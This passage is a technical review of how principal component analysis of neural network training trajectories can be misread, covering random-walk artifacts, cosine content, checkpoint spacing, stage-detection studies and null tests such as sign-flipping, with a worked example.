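This is good evidence that the early movement continued in a useful direction, because extending the path of a random walk would, on average, take it further from its eventual position. But when Wei and colleagues extrapolated from the first 75 steps, the models predicted for step 100 already had most of the gain, and continuing to step 500 added only three to six percentage points.

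PCA contributed little, since extrapolating the raw weights from two checkpoints worked nearly as well. PC1's large share of the variance and nearly straight time course would also have been poor evidence of a dominant direction, because a random walk produces similar values. In one typical array, PC1 held 81% of the variance in the first five components, compared with 84% for a random walk. A straight line fitted PC1's time course with an R² above 0.98 for most arrays, but it also fits the quarter sine of a random walk with an R² of 0.96.

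The extrapolation also depends on how many early training steps it uses. When predicted from only the first 50 steps, the 8-billion-parameter model at step 1,000 scored 22.7%, far below its score before training. Predicted from the first 125 steps, it scored 85.6%. The best window differed between models, and Wei and colleagues say researchers have to find it by testing.

### Errors of equal size

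Honarvar controlled for the amount of weight movement in an experiment on a small transformer. The transformer's task was to find an earlier copy of the last symbol and recall which symbol came after it. Honarvar derived directions from the weight changes between checkpoints and ranked them by their effect on the network's output, then retrained the network from the same initial weights while blocking movement along some of these directions.

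| Directions blocked | Accuracy on new examples after 7,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| The one with the largest effect on the output | 30% |
| One with similar movement but a smaller effect | 89% |
| The first, with its entries scrambled within each array | 96% |

The third row is the most informative control because it shows that the amount of movement does not explain the damage. A scrambled direction is a weaker control because it overlaps with hardly any of the gradient. The damage did not grow steadily with the number of blocked directions. Honarvar did not test whether the same directions recur in other runs.

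The directions in which the weights move most can also have little effect on the output. In a language model with 70 million parameters, the five directions with the largest effect on the output reproduced the changes in the output with an R² of 0.73, while the five with the most movement reached 0.13. Twenty of the 50 directions reproduced the changes in the scores for possible next words or word fragments with an R² of 0.97, but the top choice in the rebuilt scores never matched the trained model's.

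### Training within a few directions

The evidence is mostly against the idea that a network can learn by moving only along a few directions, which might be possible if those directions were enough to hold the algorithm. In Xu's earlier experiments, networks confined to 16 trajectory directions never generalised, although this also froze most of their weights. In the multi-task study, Xu weakened the part of the gradient outside the trajectory's leading directions. Weakening it by 10% to 25% prevented two-task networks from generalising within 50,000 steps, while weakening it by 50% only delayed them. Each setting had only one run, so chance may explain why the smaller reductions did more harm.

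*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) chose directions by how the final weights depend on the initial ones. Training worked when restricted to about 300 of the most suitable directions, far more than the few used to rebuild Xu's networks.

The directions that dominate the gradient may not be the ones that reduce the error. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), gradients aligned with the directions where the error had the highest curvature. Training only along these directions stopped making progress, but training without them reduced the error as usual.

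### Directions from another run

The most demanding test takes directions from an independent run. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), another study by Xu, computes the directions from one run and then retrains from the same initial weights, as Honarvar did. Because the two runs share their random initial weights, the test cannot show whether the directions would matter in a run that started from different ones.

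Networks trained from different starting weights can be equivalent even if their weights don't match, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Researchers therefore have to match the units before comparing the weights. In *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, Chijiwa (2023) did this by matching gradients along the trajectory. With the transferred weights, a network had some accuracy before any training and then learned faster than one trained from scratch. Useful information can therefore carry over between runs, but Chijiwa transferred whole trajectories, so the result does not show that a few principal directions would be enough.

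*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) avoided the matching problem by describing directions in terms of the network's inputs. The networks learned to combine two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. Before training, the researchers calculated from the task's symmetry that the network should use one of two sets of 16 input dimensions, out of 120. All 20 independent runs favoured the same set. At the end of training, that set typically contained 90% of the squared size of the input embeddings, compared with 13% expected by chance.

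Partway through training, they rotated the embeddings towards the predicted dimensions, which made the networks generalise 2.4 times as fast. As a control, they instead rotated the embeddings by the same angle towards 16 random dimensions, which made the networks generalise only 1.1 times as fast.

Networks whose embeddings and output weights could use only the predicted dimensions generalised after about 150 steps instead of 64,050. Sixteen principal directions from a trained network gave 97% accuracy, compared with less than 1% for 16 random dimensions. The principal directions therefore contained much of what the task needed, but the rest of each network could still learn freely, which is a much weaker restriction than confining every weight to 16 directions. Eight of the 20 unrestricted runs generalised fully even though they ended with only 33% to 57% of their embeddings in the predicted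 dimensions.

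## Turning points read as stages of learning

Some researchers interpret the shape of a training path as well as its direction. In a plot of PC2 against PC1, the path often moves steadily along PC1 while rising and then falling along PC2. The turning point can look like the moment when the network switched from one strategy to another.

### Why the path has to bend

A random walk draws a parabola in this plot, but the bend is not limited to random walks. Whenever PC1 rises throughout a run, PC2 has to turn back at least once, whatever the system is doing. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the values of PC1 and PC2 at snapshot i, and suppose that PC2 also only rose. The later of any two snapshots would then be at least as high on both components, so

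(aᵢ − aⱼ)(bᵢ − bⱼ) ≥ 0

for every pair. Both components average zero, so adding this up over all pairs gives n times the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ. The total would be positive, but principal components are uncorrelated, so it has to be zero. The same contradiction arises if PC2 only falls.

A real change of strategy also produces a bend, so a single bend is consistent with either a real change or a random walk. Suppose a network moves in a straight line, turns at a right angle and continues straight. PC2 can have its turning point only at the corner, so the bend marks the change exactly, however early or late it happens. In a random walk with evenly spaced snapshots, the bend comes halfway through the run and doesn't correspond to any change of strategy.

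*the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how the bend emerges as the number of dimensions grows. A random walk in five dimensions still looks random when plotted along its first two components. In 500 dimensions, the path moves steadily from left to right, first down and then up. The post also describes how researchers misread the same curve in plots of a network's activations from layer to layer. They interpreted it as two behaviours, one that develops with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and then returns to its starting level. Many networks add each layer's output to the result of the previous layer, so the activations form a trajectory even though no training is taking place.

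### Bends as milestones

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, used such bends to help divide training into stages. In-context learning is a network's ability to improve at a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. The team trained a language model with about 3 million weights and a smaller transformer that solved regression problems, and ran PCA on the networks' outputs for a fixed set of inputs.

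They looked for sudden turns and for vertices, which are points where the curvature of the path reaches a maximum or minimum. They gave a point special significance only if one of these features appeared at the same training step in the plot of every pair of leading components. This rule excludes an ideal random walk. Its plot of PC2 against PC1 has only one vertex, at the midpoint, where the S-shaped plot of PC3 against PC1 is straight. But uneven steps or checkpoints distort both curves, and only simulations could show how often the features would then coincide by chance.

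The first three components in the language model held 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance, which is a reason for caution because the shares for a random walk are 61%, 15% and 7%. Hoogland and colleagues apply this baseline elsewhere, to the vectors that represent each position in the text. These vectors also traced Lissajous curves, but PC1 held 94.2% of the variance, and the researchers concluded that the vectors lay roughly along a line, possibly curved.

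Their main evidence for stages came from the local learning coefficient, which measures a solution's complexity by how much the error rises when the weights change slightly. They placed the boundaries between stages where this coefficient levelled off.

| Network | Stage boundaries (training step) | Matching features of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6,500 and 17,000 | 7,000 and 17,700 |
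| Regression model | 1,000, 40,000 and 126,000 | 2,500, 34,500 and 106,100 |

The agreement is close for the language model and looser for the regression model, which also had a feature at step 168,900 with no matching boundary. Direct measurements make the language model's stages more convincing. They show, for example, that the model developed induction heads between steps 8,500 and 17,000, which the path alone would not have revealed. Induction heads are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and look at what followed it.

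Hoogland and colleagues also warn that too few checkpoints can make a smooth bend look like a sharp corner. Earlier researchers had seen such a corner in language models with up to 13 billion parameters. With more checkpoints, the smaller model's trajectory curved smoothly at the corresponding point.

### Two solutions to one regression problem

The later study by Carroll and colleagues tests the interpretation of a bend more thoroughly because it compares many training runs in which the network could learn either of two known solutions.

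Each input sequence contained 16 examples. Each example paired a list x of eight random numbers with a value y, equal to t · x plus a little noise. The eight-number vector t, called the task, was the same throughout a sequence but hidden from the network, which had to predict each y from the examples before it. In each run, the training tasks came from a fixed set of M tasks, where M ranged from 1 to 32,768. One further run drew a new task for every sequence.

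One good strategy is to memorise the M tasks. The network then estimates t as a weighted average of them, giving each task a weight proportional to

exp(−E/(2σ²)),

where E is the task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. With the study's value of 0.125 for σ², a task whose total squared error is larger by 1 gets about 1/55 of the weight. This is the best possible strategy for the training tasks, but it works badly on tasks outside the set.

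The other strategy is ridge regression, which estimates t as

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X contains the earlier lists, one per row, and Y the earlier values. It does not use the list of training tasks, so it works equally well on new ones. As M grows, the two strategies make increasingly similar predictions.

Carroll and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps at each of 24 levels of task diversity and saved 2,203 checkpoints per run. They gave every checkpoint the same 512 sequences, all based on one task that was in every finite training set. Each checkpoint's 8,192 predictions formed one row of its run's table. They stacked the 24 tables and ran a single PCA on the result, a method they call joint trajectory PCA.

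Using outputs instead of weights avoids having to match hidden units between networks. It also let Carroll and colleagues plot the two ideal strategies. They added these points after the PCA, so the points did not affect the principal directions.

The first two components explained 27.5% of the variance. PC1 tracked the networks' error on the shared task, and PC2 tracked the difference between memorising and ridge regression.

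| Number of training tasks | Error on new tasks | Path in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | No clear dip followed by a rise | Directly to the memorising solution |
| 16 to 128 | Falls towards that of ridge regression, then rises | Towards ridge regression, then to the memorising solution |
| 182 and 256 | Falls, then partly rises | Ends between the two |
| 362 or more | Falls and stays low | Directly to ridge regression |

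The runs with 6 and 8 tasks showed a partial dip in error. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached a general solution, then moved away from it to one that fitted their training tasks better.

Carroll and colleagues explain this change as a trade-off between error and complexity. In Bayesian statistics, the cost of a solution after n observations is approximately

nL + λ log n,

where L is its average error and λ is its local learning coefficient. The first term grows faster, so a simple but less accurate solution can be better at first and lose later. As M increased, the complexity of the memorising networks rose past that of the ridge networks at about the point where the temporary approach to ridge regression began to appear. This measurement supports the explanation without using PCA. But the theory also predicts that every network should eventually memorise its tasks, and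 those with 362 or more tasks did not do so during training. Carroll and colleagues leave the reason open.

### Why they believed the bend

Carroll and colleagues warn that turning points in the first few components may not reflect anything meaningful in the data. They treat the bend as meaningful only because it agrees with the error on new tasks.

The turning points of PC2 coincided with the minimum error on new tasks, which came at about step 2,600 with 16 training tasks and step 14,700 with 128. This is a good check because the PCA used neither the new tasks nor any correct answers. There is no reason to expect a bend that came only from the time order of the snapshots to follow the error minimum across a nearly sixfold range of times.

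Two other analyses support Carroll and colleagues' interpretation of PC2. The memorising and ridge strategies differ most in the first few predictions of a sequence, before the examples determine the task, and PC2 depended most on the third, fourth and fifth predictions. They also measured how far the networks' outputs were from each ideal strategy. This matters because points that are far apart can look close in a plot that omits 72.5% of the variance.

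### What several runs add

In PCA of a single run, PC1 and PC2 must be uncorrelated within that run, so the path has to bend, but in joint PCA they only have to be uncorrelated over all the runs together. Suppose one run passes through the points (0, 0), (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), and another through (0, 0), (1, −0.5) and (2, −1). Joint PCA takes the horizontal axis as PC1 and the vertical axis as PC2, and neither path bends. PCA of either run alone would find a single straight line.

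The random-walk baseline changes too. If 24 independent random walks start from the same point in a space of many dimensions, the leading joint components separate the walks from each other. Each walk follows a quarter of a sine wave in both PC1 and PC2, so it appears as a nearly straight line in the plot. The first two components together hold only about 7% of the variance, compared with 76% for one walk. The measured 27.5% is far below the baseline for a single walk but about four times the baseline for 24 independent ones. This comparison is only rough, because a low effective dimension would raise the baseline and the real runs were not independent.

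The real networks started from identical weights and learned related tasks, so they probably shared part of their movement. Shared movement can produce the usual cosines and give every run the same bend at the same time. It cannot explain why some runs go directly to one solution, others go directly to the other, and those in between change course.

The mix of runs also helps explain why PC2 has a clear meaning. Twelve of the 24 runs ended near a memorising solution and ten near ridge regression. A direction that separates two such groups has a large variance regardless of the order of the snapshots, as in ordinary PCA of independent samples. A stricter test would compute the principal components only from runs that went straight to one solution, then project the intermediate runs onto them. The runs whose bends are in question would then not influence PC2.

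However, differences between runs may not be meaningful, because random movement could add a different trend to each run and shift the peak of a shared bend. The orderly change from low to high task diversity is also weaker evidence than 24 independent experiments would be, because each set of training tasks contained all the smaller sets, so neighbouring runs had similar data. Smooth variation from one run to the next can produce waves in PCA, just as smooth variation over time does. The agreement with error on new tasks is harder to explain in this way.

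All the runs used the same random seed. Carroll and colleagues note that joint PCA could also compare runs that differ only in their seeds. That would show how much the paths vary by chance at a fixed level of task diversity.

### Checkpoint spacing

Carroll and colleagues combined two sets of checkpoints. One was evenly spaced, at every 100 steps. The other was logarithmic, with each checkpoint about 1.2% later than the one before, except at the start, where the gap cannot be smaller than one step. When they repeated the PCA on each set separately, the logarithmic set gave curves similar to those from the combined set, but the evenly spaced set gave noticeably different ones.

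This happens because PCA gives every snapshot the same weight, however much training it represents. Near the end of the run, neighbouring logarithmic checkpoints are almost 1,800 training steps apart, so the later part of training has little influence on the result. The table compares the three choices, and its last column gives the approximate turning point of PC2 for a single random walk with constant step size.

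| Checkpoints | Number | Share from the first 15,000 steps | Turning point of PC2 in a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 1,501 | 10% | Step 75,000 |
| Both sets | 2,203 | 30% | Step 60,000 |
| Logarithmic | about 710 | 73% | Step 35,000 |

The turning points come from a calculation for a walk recorded at uneven intervals. Let w(t) be the density of checkpoints at time t. In many dimensions, each component u(t) then satisfies

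u″(t) = −μ w(t) u(t),

with zero slope at both ends, where μ is a constant that is larger for later components. The same equation describes a vibrating string with free ends and uneven weight. With even spacing, the solutions are the usual cosines. Adding checkpoints to one part of the run is like making that part of the string heavier, which draws the turning point towards it.

In the runs with 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks reached its minimum within the first 15,000 steps. Only a tenth of the evenly spaced snapshots fall in that period, so the later part of training largely determines their principal components. This probably explains much of the difference that Carroll and colleagues observed.

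These runs also turned much earlier than a random walk would with the same checkpoints. The timing is only weak evidence against the artifact, because a network's outputs may change faster early in training, and a random walk that slows down also turns earlier.

Even spacing gives equal weight to equal amounts of training, while logarithmic spacing emphasises the early changes, and neither is more correct than the other. If a bend appears with only one spacing, or moves far when the spacing changes, its position does not identify a particular moment in training.

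### PC1 as a clock of development

In the comments on *the purposeful drunkard*, one commenter agreed that published papers had misread such curves, but argued that the turning points can still be meaningful. If a system develops in stages, PC1 tends to become a "developmental clock", which measures progress instead of elapsed time. The turning point of PC2 then tends to mark the midpoint of development, even if it is far from the middle of the run. Later components would divide development into smaller parts.

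The commenter had seen this in a few systems and had worked out part of a proof before stopping, and advised readers to take the story "with a grain of salt". Carroll and colleagues interpret PC1 similarly, and in their study it followed the error on the shared task.

A random walk that changes speed shows why the conjecture is plausible but incomplete. Suppose the walk makes half of its total squared movement in the first 10% of the run and the other half in the remaining 90%. With evenly spaced checkpoints, the string equation puts the turning point of PC2 at 40% of the run, when two thirds of the squared movement is complete. The change of speed therefore shifts the turning point away from the middle of the run, but not as far as the midpoint of the squared movement, which is at 10%. If the checkpoints were instead spaced evenly by squared movement, the turning point would fall exactly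 at that midpoint.

PCA can therefore track how far the weights have moved, at least with suitable checkpoints. But this walk has no stages and no change of strategy at its midpoint, so a bend halfway through a network's training is not evidence of either. The evidence for a real change is stronger when the change happens well before or after the midpoint and the bend occurs at the same point, as at the corner of a path made of two straight lines. Researchers can test this by altering the training data so that the change comes earlier or later, and checking whether the bend shifts along with a separate measure of the network's abilities.

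## Which protein tests carry over to network training

Protein researchers usually run a simulation to estimate the protein's equilibrium distribution, meaning which shapes it takes and how often it takes each one. This assumes that the simulation is long enough to reach equilibrium. In *Convergence and equilibrium in molecular dynamics simulations*, Ormeño and General (2024) call this assumption essential and often overlooked, and they test it on trajectories of up to 100 microseconds. When PC1 looks like a cosine, researchers can extend the simulation. If the protein then moves back and forth between shapes many times, they can estimate the distribution.

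Training, unlike a protein simulation, is meant to move the weights away from their starting point, and it usually stops when the network performs well enough, before the weights have any stable distribution. A lack of convergence, which is a serious flaw in a protein simulation, is therefore normal in a training run. Training for longer does not settle the question, because the network may go on to learn something else.

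Tests that compare separate runs carry over to network training better than tests of a single time course. Kühn and Rosenow distinguish the covariance of the weights over one infinitely long run from their covariance at a fixed step across many runs. For a protein at equilibrium, one very long simulation and many separate copies give the same covariance. During training, only the covariance across runs has a fixed value to estimate, so more runs are needed instead of a longer one.

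### Cosine content

A high cosine content shows that the weights moved from one end of a direction to the other, as they should in training, but it doesn't distinguish drift from diffusion. A low value is more informative because it counts against both steady drift and a free random walk in many dimensions. That inference holds only if the steps stay about the same size. If the learning rate changes, researchers should first space the snapshots evenly by squared movement, because otherwise even a pure random walk will depart from a cosine.

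A guide to protein simulation from the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry recommends comparing different parts of the trajectory to test whether a principal direction is meaningful. This comparison is harder to interpret for network training. If the two halves of a run give different directions, the network may simply have learned something different in the second half.

Another protein practice, joining separate runs end to end, would mislead network researchers because it lowers the cosine content even when no run has converged. *New Insight into Mechanisms of Protein Adaptation to High Temperatures*, a study of enzymes, joined ten simulations of each enzyme. The cosine content was significantly lower for the joined trajectory than for the single runs, and the study concluded that multiple runs can give well-converged sampling. But for ten unrelated random walks from the same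 starting point, none of which has converged, the cosine content of the joined PC1 averages only about 0.1.

### Overlap and the order of hidden units

Comparing principal directions between runs tests whether a direction recurs. This is straightforward for proteins, because each column of the data table describes the same atom in every run. Hidden units have no such fixed identity, because swapping them along with their weights does not change the network's output. A layer of 1,024 units has about 10²⁶⁴⁰ equivalent orders.

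In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) trained 350 small networks to classify Reddit posts and 560 to rate Yelp reviews, using data from successive periods and ten random seeds per period. In a plot of the first two principal components, the networks clustered by seed before Guan matched their hidden units and by the period of their training data afterward.

Researchers can avoid having to match units between runs by starting every run from the same weights, which usually keeps the units in the same places. But a shared start also makes the runs' displacements more similar, because weight decay shrinks the same starting weights in every run. In Xu's 4,000-step language-model runs, this shrinkage alone could give the displacements of two runs a cosine of 0.28. Researchers can estimate how much of the overlap does not depend on the task by comparing these runs with runs trained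 on a different task from the same start.

Runs from different starts need their units aligned before they are compared. Guan listed each unit's incoming and outgoing weights, paired the units whose lists were most similar, and then repeated the pairing against an average network. For a trajectory, researchers should choose one pairing per run and apply it to every snapshot, since a new pairing at each checkpoint would look like movement. Alignment also raises the overlap expected by chance. For two sets of random weights the size of Guan's Yelp network, the best pairing would raise the typical cosine between them from about 0.002 to about 0.1. Pairing does not remove every ambiguity, because in many networks, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the output unchanged.

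The baseline should therefore go through the same procedure as the data. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, applies the same procedure to two kinds of controls: untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. It counts a result for a trained network only if the result exceeds the 95th percentile of these controls.

Comparing networks by their outputs avoids the problem of hidden units. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses predictions to analyse many randomly initialised runs together. In its linear models, the initial errors of all the runs share a component equal to the correct answers with the sign reversed. Every successful run has to remove this component, so a leading direction in the outputs will recur whenever the networks learn the task, even if they learn it in different ways. To distinguish strategies,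 researchers need known solutions to compare with, like the two that Carroll and colleagues projected into their plot.

### A late window at constant learning rate

The closest match to a protein simulation is a stretch of late training at a constant learning rate, when the network's performance has stopped changing. In theory, the weights could then settle into a stable distribution. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) summarises the standard result, which requires noise that is constant and equally strong in every direction, and an error with no flat directions around its minimum. Real networks violate both conditions.

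Network weights also keep moving after performance has converged, as *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) found when it resumed training image networks that had reached that point. Kühn and Rosenow trained their image classifier for 100 passes through the data, until it classified every training example correctly, and then held the learning rate constant for 20 more. The weights still drifted in a nearly straight line. The fluctuations looked roughly stable only after Kühn and Rosenow subtracted the average velocity.

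This subtraction is reasonable, but it creates a new problem for PCA. Subtracting the average velocity from a pure random walk makes it end where it began. Its first two components then each explain about 30% of the variance, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. A researcher could easily mistake this for a network orbiting a minimum. Cosine content does not help detect the error, because for such a walk it can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.72. Kühn and Rosenow avoided the problem by measuring variance along directions of curvature instead of principal directions.

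Even Kühn and Rosenow's window of 20,000 steps was short for the flatter directions. They measured 5,000 of the network's 137,000 directions, and the flattest one they measured had a curvature of about 0.005. At their learning rate and momentum, the restoring force in that direction takes about 29,000 steps to act. The other 132,000 directions are flatter still, but they also contribute to the network's accuracy. When Kühn and Rosenow removed the part of the weights along all 5,000 measured directions, accuracy on new images fell from 63% to 44%, still far above the 10% expected from guessing. A late window can therefore test for equilibrium in the steeper directions, but for much of the network it has the same problem as a protein simulation that is too short.

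### Choosing a null

To find out whether a result could have arisen by chance, researchers randomise part of the data and repeat the analysis. What they randomise determines which hypothesis they test.

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | Hypothesis tested |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the snapshots | Every position, and each direction's share of the variance | The positions have no time order |
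| Order of the steps | Every step, and the displacement from start to end | The steps could have come in any order |
| Sign of each step | Each step's length, axis and place in the order | Each step was as likely to go backwards as forwards |
| Direction of each step | Each step's length | The steps have no preferred directions |

Shuffling the snapshots doesn't change PC1's share of the variance, so it can test only the time course. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) shuffles the words of a text for this purpose. Such a test is far too easy for a training path to pass, because the expected cosine content of 200 snapshots in random order is 0.005, and almost any smooth path will exceed that.

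Shuffling tests have caused the same problem in other fields. In *PhysSAE*, every smooth quantity passed a shuffling test by more than five standard deviations, so the study rejected the test. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), a study of brain responses to speech, found that shuffling gave by far the narrowest range of chance results and made the test too lenient.

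Shuffling each weight's values separately makes matters worse, because it turns the snapshots into nearly independent samples. PC1's expected share for 200 snapshots then drops to about 0.5%, so even a driftless random walk, where PC1's share is 61%, would look highly significant.

*CANNs* (2026), a toolkit for analysing networks of neurons, shifts each neuron's recording by a different amount in time and moves the part that runs off the end back to the beginning. This keeps each recording smooth but breaks the timing relationships between neurons. The method could suit a late window of training in which the weights only fluctuate. Over a full training run, however, the weights end far from where they began, so the shift would insert a large artificial jump into each weight's trajectory.

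Shuffling the steps cannot detect constant drift, but it can reveal a change of direction. Suppose a network takes 100 equal steps in one direction and then 100 at a right angle to it. PC1 explains 80% of the variance in this path. Shuffling the steps makes the path run almost straight along the diagonal, which raises PC1's share to more than 99%. A PC1 share well below those of the shuffled paths is therefore evidence that the original path turned.

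*Progressive Cramming* used this kind of shuffle to test whether large steps come in clusters. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the correlation between the lengths of successive steps was 0.44, compared with about zero after shuffling, and every trajectory's correlation exceeded the 95th percentile of its shuffled copies. For the 135-million-parameter model, the correlation was zero, and only 10% of trajectories exceeded that percentile. Longer trajectories make the test more sensitive, but that alone would not raise the correlation.

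The best test for drift is to flip the signs of the steps at random and compare PC1's share of the variance before and after. Principal components depend on the steps only through their inner products, and flipping signs changes only the inner products between different steps. If the steps are all perpendicular, those inner products are zero, so every flipped copy has the same PC1 share as the original. If the steps consistently point a little in the same direction, the original has a larger share than most of the copies.

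The test also takes little computation. For 200 checkpoints, the inner products form a 199 by 199 table, however large the network is. After calculating this table once, a researcher can analyse a thousand flipped copies without returning to the weights. As *CANNs* points out, the smallest possible p-value with S random copies is 1/(S + 1), so reaching 0.001 takes 999 copies.

Momentum can also make a sign-flip test falsely indicate drift. If the effect of a gradient lasts longer than the interval between checkpoints, neighbouring steps point the same way even without lasting drift. Flipping blocks of consecutive steps together, with each block several times as long as that effect lasts, solves this problem.

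### PCA across separately trained models

PCA across the final weights of separately trained networks avoids the random-walk artifact, because no network builds on the steps of another. These weights are much closer to the independent samples that the usual interpretation of PCA assumes.

In Guan's study, for example, PC1 held 7.35% of the variance across the 350 Reddit networks and 7.74% across the 560 Yelp networks after their hidden units were matched. The right comparison is with unrelated networks, for which PC1 would hold only about 0.3% and 0.2%, rather than with a random walk, for which it would hold 61%. Guan's percentages, though small, are therefore better evidence of shared structure than most of the large ones from single training paths.

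The networks also formed a coherent path from the earliest period to the latest. This path needs more caution because the data changed gradually, and smooth change can produce waves in PCA without any accumulated steps. Guan divided the path into distinct periods and found that networks performed better on data from their own period. The ordering by time is convincing, but the exact boundaries add little, because dividing the timeline into equal blocks gave nearly the same advantage. On the Reddit data, the gain in F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.109 for Guan's periods and 0.104 for the equal blocks.

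### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains a network at a constant learning rate and saves 200 evenly spaced checkpoints. In a centred PCA of these checkpoints, PC1 explains 75% of the variance and has a cosine content of 0.97. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* treats a path as effectively one-dimensional when PC1 explains more than 70% of the variance, so this path would qualify.

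The researcher can conclude that the weights made a net movement along PC1 during the run. Several explanations fit the numbers:

- A constant drift about 8% as large as the random change between checkpoints would give a share of 75%.
- A driftless random walk over about 30 effective dimensions would have an expected cosine content of 0.97. Its share would typically be 61%, give or take 7 percentage points, so 75% would be unusual but possible.
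- Weight decay that shrinks the starting weights to 37% of their original size would also give a cosine content of 0.97.

The researcher next calculates the movement due to weight decay, subtracts it and repeats the PCA. If the first component still explains 75% of the variance, the researcher makes 999 copies of the trajectory, each with the signs of its steps flipped at random, and runs the PCA on each copy. If 100 copies reach 75%, the p-value is about 0.1 and there is no good evidence of drift. If none does, the p-value is 0.001 and a random walk without drift is a poor explanation. Any drift could still come from the optimiser or the network's design instead of the task.

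The researcher then trains again from the same starting weights with the examples in a different order. Even if both runs have the same drift, their PC1 directions will not match closely. At a share of 75%, noise makes up about half of PC1's squared length, and this half differs between runs. The expected cosine between the two directions is therefore about 0.5, which gives an overlap of about 0.24. A researcher who expected a value near 1 would wrongly reject a real direction. Averaging the PC1 directions from ten runs, after matching their signs, would reduce the typical angle between PC1 and the shared drift from about 45° to 18°.

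To test whether the direction depends on the task, the researcher can train control networks from the same starting weights with the correct answers randomly shuffled among the training examples. If PC1 of the control runs overlaps with the averaged direction as much as PC1 of the real runs does, the direction is not specific to what the network learned. If the overlap is much lower, the researcher can repeat the comparison with different starting weights, after matching hidden units across networks.

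Only an intervention can show that movement along the direction matters for performance. In a new run, the researcher removes the part of every update u that lies along the averaged direction v, which has length one:

u − (u · v)v.

This should happen after the optimiser has computed the update, because AdamW would otherwise rescale what remains.

The intervention needs controls. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, uses two kinds of control direction. One comes from repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels, and the other is a random direction with the same covariance as the model's internal states. For network weights, the runs with reassigned answers correspond to the shuffled labels. Multiplying each training step by a random number from a normal distribution and adding the results gives a random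 direction with the right covariance. The researcher should block enough control directions to remove as much movement as blocking v does, for the reason Honarvar's experiment illustrated.

Suppose blocking v prevents the network from learning one of the several skills it normally learns, blocking the controls does little harm, and moving an early checkpoint along v improves that same skill. These results would support interpreting v as part of a learned mechanism, especially if they recur in runs with other starting weights. If blocking v does no harm, v may still have mattered in the original runs, because the network may have found another way to learn the skill.

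Another test is to change the training data. *Patterning* (2026) applies PCA to measurements of how a language model's parts respond to small changes in its data. PC2 separates induction patterns, in which an earlier sequence repeats, from other text. When the researchers removed these patterns from the training data, PC2 explained 0.98% of the variance, compared with 2.24% in the original model and 2.96% in a retrained baseline. These figures come from single runs and do not describe a path through weight space, but the same approach would work there. If v belongs to a mechanism for a particular skill, it should weaken or disappear when the network is trained without the data needed to learn that skill.
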